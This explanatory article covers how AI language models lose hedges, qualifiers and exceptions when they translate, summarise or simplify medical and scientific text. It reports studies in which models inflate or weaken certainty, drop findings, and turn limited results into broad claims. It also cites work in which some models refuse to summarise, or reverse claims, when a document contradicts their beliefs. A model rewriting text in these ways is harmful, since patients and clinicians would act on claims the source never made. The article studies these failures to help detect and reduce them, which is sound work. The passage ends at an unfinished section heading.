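# Signaling information loss when AI systems translate or compress safety-critical text

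## What can be lost when a text is translated or shortened

Translating, summarising or simplifying a document can change or remove some of its meaning. Language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) programs that generate text, now do much of this work, including for medical, legal and regulatory documents in which one word such as "possible", "may" or "unless" can determine what the reader does next. The original document is the *source text*, and the AI system's translation, summary or plain-language version is the *output*. Signalling information loss means telling the reader of the output that something specific in the source text may be missing or altered.

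A single word expressing uncertainty can affect how a doctor treats a patient. In an example from MIT News, a doctor who reads "possible pneumonia" in a chest X-ray report may order a follow-up scan, while one who reads "likely pneumonia" may also prescribe antibiotics. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which such a word was lost. A radiologist had written that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses, might explain an enlarged space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 (8B), a small language model, paraphrased the sentence to say that the disease was the cause. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase could start treating a condition that nobody had diagnosed.

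### An invented scan report

The following example is invented. A radiologist reports on the chest scan of a patient who already takes apixaban, a drug that slows blood clotting:

> Small filling defect, possibly an embolism; artefact cannot be excluded. A repeat scan should be done within 48 hours. The patient may continue apixaban unless bleeding occurs.

A language model rewrites the report for the patient:

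> The scan shows a clot. You will have another scan. Keep taking apixaban.

A filling defect is a gap in the dye that makes blood vessels visible on a scan. An embolism is a clot that has travelled through the blood and lodged in a vessel, here an artery of the lung. An artefact is a mark that the scanning process creates. Real reports come close to this wording. *Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample in which a filling defect "may represent an embolus but could also be an artifact".

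The output is short and easy to follow, and it has lost five things that matter.

"Possibly" is gone. It is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, like "suggests" or "cannot be excluded". Hedges belong to *epistemic modality*, the wording that tells a reader how likely or certain something is ("this may be an embolism"). A change that makes a claim sound more certain in the output than in the source text is *certainty inflation*: "possibly an embolism" becomes "shows a clot". Belem and colleagues write the change as a subtraction. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

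δ = c(output) − c(source text)

A positive δ means the translated or shortened text sounds more certain than the original (inflation), a negative δ means it sounds less certain, and zero means the certainty is unchanged. Scoring each text separately tends to miss small shifts, so δ is estimated by comparing the two side by side.

The output also leaves out the competing explanation, that the mark might be an artefact. This is an *omission*, meaning information in the source text that is absent from the output. It makes the lost hedge worse, because a patient who has never heard of artefacts has no reason to ask whether the clot is real. Naming an alternative is a very common way to hedge. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, used a language model to extract hedging phrases from chest X-ray reports. The most frequent was the word "or",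 which occurred 373 times, compared with 239 for "likely" and 215 for "may".

When "should be done within 48 hours" becomes "you will have another scan", the text loses a *qualifier*, which is a condition, exception, time limit or restriction to a group (such as "in adults over 65" in a dosing rule) that narrows a statement. Without the time limit, an appointment next month looks acceptable. The new wording also suggests that somebody has already booked the scan, whereas "should be done" means that somebody still has to arrange it.

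Changing "may continue apixaban" to "keep taking apixaban" turns a permission into an instruction. Wording that marks what is required, permitted or forbidden, such as "visitors must not enter", is called *deontic modality*. The English word "may" can be confusing because it expresses likelihood in "may be an embolism" but permission in "may continue apixaban".

The loss of the exception, "unless bleeding occurs", is probably the most dangerous of the five. Apixaban makes bleeding harder to stop, and a patient who starts to bleed and follows the output exactly will keep taking the drug.

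All five are failures of *faithfulness*, the degree to which the output carries the meaning of the source text, whether or not the source is true. "The scan shows a clot" is unfaithful because the radiologist wrote "possibly", and it remains unfaithful even if the repeat scan confirms an embolism. A translation that accurately reproduces a wrong dose is faithful but harmful. Belem and colleagues use the term *epistemic faithfulness* for the narrower requirement that a rewrite preserve the source's degree of certainty along with its content.

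### Whose uncertainty?

The doubt expressed in the source text, the model's uncertainty about its own output, and the reader's resulting belief can differ completely, but discussions of AI and uncertainty often fail to distinguish them.

The author's doubt is part of the source text's content, like a date or a dose, and there is good evidence that it carries information. Kidson, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism and the value of CT pulmonary angiography follow-up*, studied 260 patients at a hospital in Bath whose radiologists had reported a lung embolism that nobody was looking for. Doctors sent 65 of them for a dedicated scan, which confirmed the embolism in 34 (52%). The scan confirmed 23 of the 32 cases where the original report used wording from the two most certain of five grades, and 11 of the 33 where the wording was more doubtful. Doctors mostly rechecked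 the doubtful cases, so the 52% does not apply to all 260, but the gap between firm and hedged wording is large.

Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026), in *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, sorted 983 CT reports from a Bangkok hospital by their wording. Appendicitis was present in 95.2% of patients whose reports had positive wording such as "consistent with appendicitis", in 35.5% of those with indeterminate wording such as "possible" or "cannot be excluded", and in 0.8% of those with negative wording. A rewrite that turns "possible appendicitis" into "appendicitis" therefore makes a diagnosis that is right about one time in three look almost certain.

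Some hedges convey less information than this. According to *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* (2024), radiologists also hedge out of legal caution or to soften bad news, and they should keep hedging to a minimum. The Bangkok data partly support this view. Two radiologists reread the text of the 152 indeterminate reports, without the images, and judged that 33 of them meant "no appendicitis". Only one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. So an expert with the whole report can sometimes safely discount an empty hedge. This does not justify a program deleting hedges for a patient, who has no way of knowing that anyone made such a judgement.

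A model's uncertainty about its own output is different from the uncertainty an author expresses in the text. A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce next, and researchers call it *calibrated* if those probabilities match how often it is right. Belem and colleagues treat calibration and expressed certainty as separate axes. A translation model can give a probability close to 1 to the German "möglicherweise" as a rendering of "possibly", even though the author is expressing doubt. Conversely, an author who writes "PE ruled out" has no doubt, but the model may split its probability between "pulmonary embolism" and "pleural effusion", since doctors use the abbreviation for both. A model's confidence score therefore cannot be relied on to reveal a lost hedge, because the model may well drop the hedge and produce "the scan shows a clot" with high confidence.

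How certain a phrase sounds depends on the reader as well as the words. *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer centre, asked radiologists and the physicians who receive their reports to rank certainty terms. The two groups' averages were close ("suggestive of" scored 7.8 among radiologists and 7.59 among the physicians), but individuals varied widely. Rabaey and colleagues had language models rank 42 hedging phrases by certainty, then showed six doctors 50 pairs of those phrases. The doctors' choices matched the ranking between 66% and 86% of the time.

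Even a complete and accurate text can leave the wrong impression. Liu and colleagues discuss the sentence "No evidence of pulmonary embolism to the lobar level". It looks reassuring, but "to the lobar level" means there could still be a clot in the smaller branches of the artery. A summary that stops at "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" loses this qualifier, and even one that keeps it may falsely reassure a patient who does not know what a lobar artery is.

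### Why a summary has to lose something

Shortening a text means choosing what to leave out, and simplifying it means replacing exact terms with more familiar, less exact ones. Translation also requires choices, even when it shortens nothing, because languages divide up meanings differently.

The source text usually omits information already. Rabaey and colleagues point out that radiologists leave out much of their reasoning to keep reports brief. For example, a report may mention "congestive heart failure" but not an enlarged heart, which often accompanies it. The reader then cannot tell whether the heart was a normal size or the radiologist left the finding out. They call this *implicit uncertainty*, in contrast to the *explicit uncertainty* of hedges. A summary can omit still more, so someone who reads only the summary cannot tell whether a missing finding was absent from the patient,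 from the report or only from the summary.

Some loss is certain, so a warning that "information may have been lost" is always true and therefore uninformative. A reasonable test is to mention a loss only if the missing information would change what the reader does. In the invented scan report, the patient is better off without the term "filling defect", so its removal needs no mention. The patient should be told about the five losses, because someone who knew about them might ask whether the clot is real, chase the appointment, discuss whether to stay on the drug, or stop taking it and call a doctor when bleeding starts.

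The output also drops "small", and it is harder to judge whether that matters. The omission would probably not change what the patient does, but it might matter to a doctor weighing treatment for a doubtful clot against the risk of bleeding. The same omission can therefore be harmless in a leaflet and serious in a handover note, so comparing the two texts is not enough to determine which losses matter.

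### Hedges with a fixed meaning

Hedges are vague in ordinary English, but some professions have assigned them agreed values on published scales. In those professions' documents, changing a hedge changes the value, and anyone can check the difference against the scale.

In medicine, the best-known scheme comes from the GRADE Working Group, which developed a method for rating how far to trust the evidence about a treatment. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, set out the wording for systematic reviews, studies that pool the existing research on a question. The reviewer first picks the level of certainty, then judges the size of the effect, and then takes the sentence from a template. For a moderate-sized effect the choices are:

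| Certainty of the evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | X reduces the outcome |
| Moderate | X probably (or likely) reduces the outcome |
| Low | X may reduce the outcome; the evidence suggests X reduces the outcome |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on the outcome |

The certainty level reflects statistical precision, risk of bias, disagreement between studies, and how directly the studies address the question. Santesso and colleagues cite a review in which waiving fees for cataract surgery nearly doubled uptake (risk ratio 1.94, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 3.31), but the evidence was of low certainty. Their template therefore says that waiving fees "may increase" uptake. If "may" is dropped, the sentence says that waiving fees increases uptake, which is the wording reserved for high certainty, two levels up.

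The template's words for certainty were partly a matter of convention. Half or more of the people surveyed rejected "likely", "appears" and "suggests" as markers of low certainty, and some objected that "may" could equally mean "may not". The template still kept "may" and "suggests". A reader who does not know the template cannot be expected to tell the exact level of certainty from the word.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, attaches percentages to its words. In the panel's 2021 report on the physical science, Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, give this scale:

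| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high *confidence*, grades the evidence and the agreement within it. One sentence can use both scales, as in the statement that rainfall over land has *likely* increased since 1950, and faster since the 1980s, with *medium confidence*. The italics mark these as defined terms, so a plain-text output can lose that signal even if it keeps every word. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports complaints that IPCC authors applied the scheme inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. The 2021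 version is still current for the physical science, since the IPCC (2026) only opened the first draft of its next report to expert review in August.

Radiology has several local schemes for expressing certainty but no universal one. *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (Horvat, Moraes and colleagues, 2026) presents a lexicon for cancer scans agreed on by a panel of 27 Brazilian and international specialists. "Consistent with" means a probability above 90%, "suggestive of" about 75%, "possible" about 50% and "less likely" below 25%. The evidence for the lexicon is the panel's agreement, and nobody has yet tested it in routine use.

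These values allow a rough estimate of how much the certainty changes in the invented scan report. On the Brazilian scale, "possibly an embolism" is about 0.5. Liu and colleagues had radiologists treat an unhedged finding as more than 90% certain. Replacing the hedged wording with "the scan shows a clot" would therefore inflate the certainty by at least 0.4.

The schemes treat "likely" and "probably" differently, so a system that swaps them when rewriting text may change the meaning. The GRADE template uses them interchangeably, so the swap is harmless in a review of treatments. On the IPCC scale, "likely" means at least 66% and "probably" has no defined value, so replacing "likely" with "probably" in a climate report removes the percentage. In scan reports from Bangkok, Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues counted "likely" appendicitis as positive and "probable" appendicitis as indeterminate,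 so the swap moves a report into a different diagnostic category.

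## How summaries and plain-language versions change the certainty of medical and scientific claims

Language models often change how certain a medical or scientific claim sounds, and most of the models tested strengthen claims more often than they weaken them. Estimates of how often the certainty changes range from one sentence in fifty to three in four. Much of that range arises because researchers counted different things, so each figure makes sense only alongside its definition.

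### Rewriting one sentence at a time

Belem and colleagues measure the problem as *certainty distortion*, the share of outputs whose expressed certainty differs from that of the source text. With δ as the change in certainty from source text to output,

certainty distortion = (number of outputs with δ ≠ 0) / (number of outputs)

The measure counts changes in both directions and ignores their size. The researchers found the changes with an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to assess the output of another model. The judge (GPT-5.4 mini) received the two texts unlabelled and rated which was more confident on a five-point scale. It rated every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted contradictory ratings as no change. Its ratings were closer to the average opinion of 129 human raters than a typical rater's were.

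The source texts were 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased each scientific finding and also rewrote it as a sentence for *The New York Times*. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also simplified it. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which the certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
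|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Simplified X-ray sentences came out better than paraphrased ones for four of the five models, which is surprising because simplifying usually changes more words. This may be because the simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and omit no important detail, whereas the paraphrase prompt was only a request for a one-sentence paraphrase.

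Most of the changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the pairs that the judge rated as clearly different, distortion in news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. The larger figures include many shifts like "show" to "demonstrate", which would rarely affect a reader's decision. They also include more serious ones, as when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed a finding that an effect "may be" strongest at first to say that it "is".

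Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 strengthened and weakened the scientific findings about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 nano strengthened three times as many as it weakened, while Llama 3.3 weakened more than it strengthened.

A hedged sentence can be strengthened more than it can be weakened, so a sample full of hedges could produce this imbalance by itself. To check, Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. Four of the five models strengthened 50–75% of the least certain scientific findings, while models weakened only 20–50% of the most certain. For X-rays, the figures were 25–30% and under 16%, with Llama 3.3 again an exception. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite even strengthened about a fifth of the most certain scientific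 findings. The imbalance therefore comes partly from a tendency to strengthen claims however certain they already are, and missing hedges are only one sign of that tendency.

### Larger models

Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models from three companies. The table gives the percentages of outputs that sounded more certain and less certain than the source text. For each task, the two percentages add up to the certainty distortion.

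| Model | News, stronger | News, weaker | X-ray paraphrase, stronger | X-ray paraphrase, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
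| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

The larger Claude models distorted certainty less when writing news, but hardly improved on X-rays. GPT-5.4 changed about as many news sentences as the smallest model in its family, but it weakened 31% and strengthened 15%, while the smallest model mostly strengthened them. Inflated certainty is common but not universal, and some models hedge claims that were firm in the original.

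Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all predate the leading models of December 2026. One model family improved on one task and another did not improve at all, so these results give no good basis for predicting how the newest models behave.

### Rewriting the same text again and again

A clinical text may pass through several rewrites, for example from a scan report to a discharge summary and then to a patient letter. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times, and compared every version with the original.

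In X-ray sentences, certainty was increasingly overstated over five rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of strengthened sentences rose by 13 to 20 percentage points between the first and fifth rounds, while the share of weakened sentences stayed almost flat. In one chain, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The first step is nearly harmless, so someone who compares each version only with the previous one could approve a change that would stand out against the original.

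The scientific findings changed mostly in the first round, and the change then levelled off. The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 hedging expressions per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. Belem and colleagues suggest that the X-ray sentences may therefore have had more hedging to lose in later rounds, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not test chains that mix different models or include human editors.

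### Hedged diagnoses in clinical documents

In longer documents, a model can leave a finding out as well as change its certainty. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, followed individual findings through 1,200 clinical documents, 200 of each of six kinds, drawn from discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A rule-based program extracted 9,184 pairs of a cue and the finding it applies to. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the cue is "cannot be excluded" and the finding is the embolism.

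The researchers sorted the cues into five levels: certainly absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may represent"), indeterminate ("unclear") and not asserted ("rule out", for something that still needs checking). Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b then wrote two outputs for each document, a short handover summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Du and colleagues scored them mainly on three rates:

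- The *target retained rate* is the share of findings in the source text that also appear in the output.
- The *uncertainty retained rate* is the share of those retained findings that keep their original level.
- The *certainty assertion rate* is the share of retained findings that lose their cue and read as definite.

Suppose a report contains ten findings and the summary mentions five, or 50%. Of those five, two (40%) keep their level of certainty and two (40%) become definite. The actual results were close to these figures. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage with a plain prompt, and the second is the percentage with a *guarded* prompt, which told the model to add nothing and not to make hedged statements definite.

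| Output and model | Findings retained | Level retained | Turned definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 → 37 | 34 → 43 | 45 → 40 |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 → 48 | 39 → 46 | 43 → 37 |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 48 → 51 | 38 → 48 | 43 → 34 |
| Handover summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 → 68 | 43 → 63 | 42 → 25 |
| Handover summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 → 62 | 46 → 63 | 38 → 24 |
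| Handover summary, gpt-oss-120b | 53 → 59 | 44 → 56 | 38 → 29 |

With the plain prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5's patient versions contained 33% of the findings and kept the original level of certainty for 34% of those, or about 11% of all the findings. The best result in the study was about 42%, for its handover summaries with the guarded prompt. A good summary leaves some findings out on purpose, so not every omission is an error. Omissions from the patient versions are more worrying, because the prompt asked for a rewrite that preserved the meaning, not a shorter text.

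Du and colleagues also tested whether a model can recognise the level of a hedge when asked directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts and definitions of the five levels, and it named the right level for 78.4% of the extracts. It did best on absent findings and worst on "possible" ones, which it had to distinguish from "probable" ones. It put two findings in the correct order of certainty 86% of the time, but ranked five findings correctly only 48% of the time.

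The same model kept the right level for only 39% of the findings it retained in patient versions. Du and colleagues conclude that recognition is not the main obstacle, and that models favour brevity and fluency over keeping hedges. The 39% is not directly comparable with the model's recognition score, because the recognition test used equal numbers from each level and supplied the definitions. Still, a model that can label most hedges when asked might be able to check its own output for lost ones.

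### Claims that lose their limits

A summary can keep the word "suggests" and still claim too much if it drops qualifiers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured such losses in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

- A statement about the people in a study becomes a *generic*, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
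- A result in the past tense moves to the present tense, so that "was associated with lower risk" becomes "lowers risk".
- A description becomes a recommendation.

In one example, the source text said that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety to the conclusion.

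The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and some models also summarised 100 full medical articles. Of the medical abstracts, 20% already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. With a plain prompt, 89% of LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries contained one. Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the original 20% and report 69% overgeneralisation. Across three prompts, the scores were 56–73% for LLaMA 3.3 70B, 45–60% for ChatGPT-4o and 26–67% for DeepSeek, which together give the study's headline range of 26–73%. Subtraction can hide changes that cancel out, so the researchers also counted the summaries that added a broad claim where the abstract had none. The range was similar, at 29–73%.

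Summaries by Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they contained a broad conclusion, although 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contained one. Newer models were mostly worse than older ones. Compared with the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 2.6 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, 9 times for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times for LLaMA 3.3 70B. ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, was an exception, with broad conclusions in only 21% of its summaries.

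Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had already written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not mean that broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%. The experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

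Some of the departures from the source text that the study measures are harmless. Many readers would see no difference between "coffee did not increase" and "coffee does not increase" irregular heartbeats. Changing a description into a recommendation is more dangerous, but it was rare where the researchers counted it separately. Four older models did so for 0.5% to 5% of abstracts, depending on the model and prompt.

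### Two in five, or one in thirty?

Claude Haiku 4.5 had very different results in two of these studies. Du and colleagues found that, with plain prompts, it turned 42–45% of retained findings into definite statements. When Belem and colleagues had it rewrite the whole Findings section of chest X-ray reports, the certainty changed in 3.4% of sentences, including 2.8% where it rose. The five models they tested ranged from 2% to 5%.

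Part of the gap arises because the two studies counted different things. Belem and colleagues divided by all the sentences they could match between the two texts, including those like "the right lung is clear", which contain no hedge to lose. Du and colleagues counted only findings with a cue. The X-ray reports in Belem and colleagues' sentence tests averaged about six sentences. If one sentence in six contained a hedge and all the inflation fell on those sentences, an overall rate of 2.8% would mean that about 17% of hedged sentences were inflated. That is much closer to the 25–30% of the least certain single sentences that most of their models inflated.

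The tasks and samples also differed. Belem and colleagues asked for either a paraphrase of the whole section or a numbered list in the original order, which leaves little room to merge or compress findings. Du and colleagues used documents that averaged 572 words, and one of their two tasks was to condense them into a brief handover. Du and colleagues also favoured documents with many levels of uncertainty, whereas Belem and colleagues required only one uncertain sentence per report.

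How each group matched the texts could matter even more. Belem and colleagues used a judge that compared the meaning of the two passages, but they have not fully validated it on whole documents. Du and colleagues used fixed lists of cues to label the source texts, and human reviewers found 82% of a sample of those labels correct. Du and colleagues do not explain exactly how they assigned a level of certainty to the wording of the outputs, and they report no human check of that step. If they used the same lists, a patient version that says "we are not sure whether this is pneumonia" could count as a definite diagnosis, because the lists do not include "not sure".

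Negated findings, which account for 3,233 of the 9,184 pairs (35%), make the figure of two in five still harder to interpret. "No evidence of pneumonia" is already certain, so a rewrite cannot inflate its certainty. The phrase can become a definite diagnosis only if the model drops the "no", which would be dangerous but is probably rare. Miscounting seems more likely, because the list of negation cues includes "no", "absent" and "negative for" but omits "not". A faithful sentence such as "the scan did not show pneumonia" could therefore be counted as a finding without a cue.

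Du and colleagues do not break the assertion rate down by level, so the share of hedged findings that became definite is uncertain. Suppose that 40% of retained findings scored as definite, and that 35% of retained findings were negated, as in the full set, while the other 65% were hedged. If none of the negated findings scored as definite, the 40% were all hedged findings, so about 62% of the hedged findings became definite (40 ÷ 65). If every negated finding scored as definite by mistake, hedged findings make up only 5 of the 40 percentage points, so about 8% of them became definite (5 ÷ 65).

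The true rate could therefore be well above or well below two in five. Belem and colleagues' result for the least certain sentences is the better guide for radiology. Most of their models made between a quarter and a third of those sentences sound more certain after a single paraphrase.

### What settings and instructions can do

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most likely next word (*greedy decoding*). The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues, however, found that greedy decoding increased distortion of certainty by 9–20%, mostly by making claims stronger.

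The two results can both be right, since a claim can become broader without becoming more certain. The comparisons also differ. Peters and Chin-Yee based theirs on 400 summaries of whole abstracts at temperature 0, while Belem and colleagues used newer models on single sentences and compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 1. If the firmer wording is usually the most likely, greedy decoding would choose it, whereas random sampling would sometimes keep the hedge. Nobody has tested that explanation. A low temperature may help to keep a conclusion within its limits, but it is not a way to protect hedges, since Du and colleagues ran all their models at 0 and still found many definite statements.

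The evidence on prompts also looks contradictory. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's overgeneralisation score rose from 26% to 67%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. They compare the increase to how people often think of something more when they try not to, but they did not test whether anything similar happens in a language model.

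Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their science prompts, one at a time: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate (invent content), and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average share of outputs that distorted the source's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The two general instructions reduced strengthening and weakening of claims about equally. Only the instruction about certainty made the two nearly equally common.

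Du and colleagues' guarded prompt raised the share of findings that kept their level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points. The prompt also told the model to preserve the original level of detail, which may account for part of the gain. The improvement was smaller for patient versions than for handover summaries, and patients are the readers least able to notice a problem.

General requests for accuracy helped somewhat in Belem and colleagues' tests, so they do not always backfire. It is sensible to tell the model what it must preserve, including the degree of certainty, and still expect many errors. Belem and colleagues also suggest generating several versions and rejecting those that change the certainty, but they have not yet tried this.

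*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) tested stricter control over the output by tying patient summaries to evidence in the health record. This brought the certainty of the summaries closer to that of the record in all three models tested, but it also made the text harder to read, with more medical terms. The researchers used partly artificial records and automatic scores, so it is unclear whether patients would understand the summaries better or worse.

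Another option is to change the source text so that its certainty is harder to drop. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the certainty in brackets, as in "(unconfirmed)", and one with it in a labelled field, as in "CERTAINTY: unverified". Claude models then compressed each claim, together with seven other notes, into 25 or 12 words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the claim's certainty 30.3% of the time with the field and 14.4% with brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the bracketed note longer did not help.

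These were short notes for an AI system's memory, written under much tighter limits than any patient leaflet. Even so, a hospital that controls its report format could easily try a separate certainty field.

### Why models drop hedges

Researchers have proposed four main causes: genre conventions, pressure to be brief, the model's own beliefs, and training on human preferences. Some have better evidence than others, and none explains all the results.

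Science journalism tends to present findings confidently, and models may have learned to do the same. In Belem and colleagues' news task, several models replaced phrases like "these studies provide evidence" with "researchers have discovered". GPT-5.4 nano usually kept the original "we find" and distorted less. Journalistic style can't fully explain the changes, because models also changed the certainty of many plain paraphrases. The same judge found a change in 44–75% of the models' news versions of the findings, compared with 23.9% of human-written ones. The journalists had different instructions and more context, so this is only a rough comparison.

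Brevity does not seem to be the main cause of inflated certainty. Removing "possibly" shortens a sentence, and Belem and colleagues found more inflation in shorter outputs. But when they looked only at news sentences within one word of the original length, several models still strengthened 45–55% of them. Du and colleagues also found that the short handover summaries kept hedges better than the patient versions did.

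Summarising does not always make a text more assertive. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used a small older model, Qwen2 (7B), to summarise 74 long Japanese medical videos. The summaries had a lower proportion of both tentative words and words expressing certainty than the transcripts. They still seem to have made bad information look more credible. A second model judging the videos accepted 32 of the 64 misleading ones as genuine from the summaries, but only one from the full transcripts.

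Belem and colleagues asked their models how far they supported each scientific finding and found almost no relationship between that support and the change in certainty (a correlation of about −0.1). This gives little evidence that models strengthen claims they agree with and weaken those they do not.

For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models generally treat as true in one version and contradicted it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised 99% of the documents whose claim agreed, but only 67% of those whose claim contradicted. All 22 model versions tested showed some gap, though it nearly disappeared on questions where models have no confident belief.

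That last result may reconcile the two studies. Few ordinary research findings contradict what a model has learned, so belief would rarely affect the results in Belem and colleagues' sample. It could matter more when a document reports something unexpected, such as a new danger in a well-regarded drug. The errors would then often be in the opposite direction, since the failures that Zahraei and colleagues describe include weakening "confirmed" to "alleges", refusing to summarise, and reversing the claim.

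Models may also trust broad scientific claims more than people do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" to scientists, laypeople, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Laypeople rated the claims as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. A model that rates such claims so highly may treat "statins reduce" as nearly equivalent to "statins reduced, in this trial". One possible reason for the high ratings, the researchers suggest, is that developers train models to trust scientific sources to limit misinformation.

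**Preference training.** Developers refine models using human judgements of which answers are better. If people prefer confident answers, the models will learn to give them. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as a cause, as do Belem and colleagues. Both teams cite earlier research on question answering in which models trained this way hedged less, but neither tested this explanation on rewriting.

Zahraei and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they compared versions of the same model saved at different stages of training. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, the gap between agreeable and contradictory documents was 6 percentage points after training on example answers and 26 points after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the gap rose from 4 to 31 points. Preference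 training can therefore make a model less faithful to its source text. It is still unknown whether it also causes the everyday change from "may" to "is", but running Belem and colleagues' test on the same saved versions would test this directly.

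## How translation merges distinctions that the source text makes

A model that rewrites an English report in English can always keep the word "possibly", but a translator may have no equally natural word for it. Languages differ in which distinctions they require speakers to mark, so two sentences with different meanings can have the same translation. Cohn-Gordon and Goodman (2019), in *Lost in Machine Translation*, give the example of "I cut my finger" and "I cut my finger off". Two translation systems rendered both as "Je me suis coupé le doigt", so a French reader can't tell whether the finger was severed.

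### How two sentences become one

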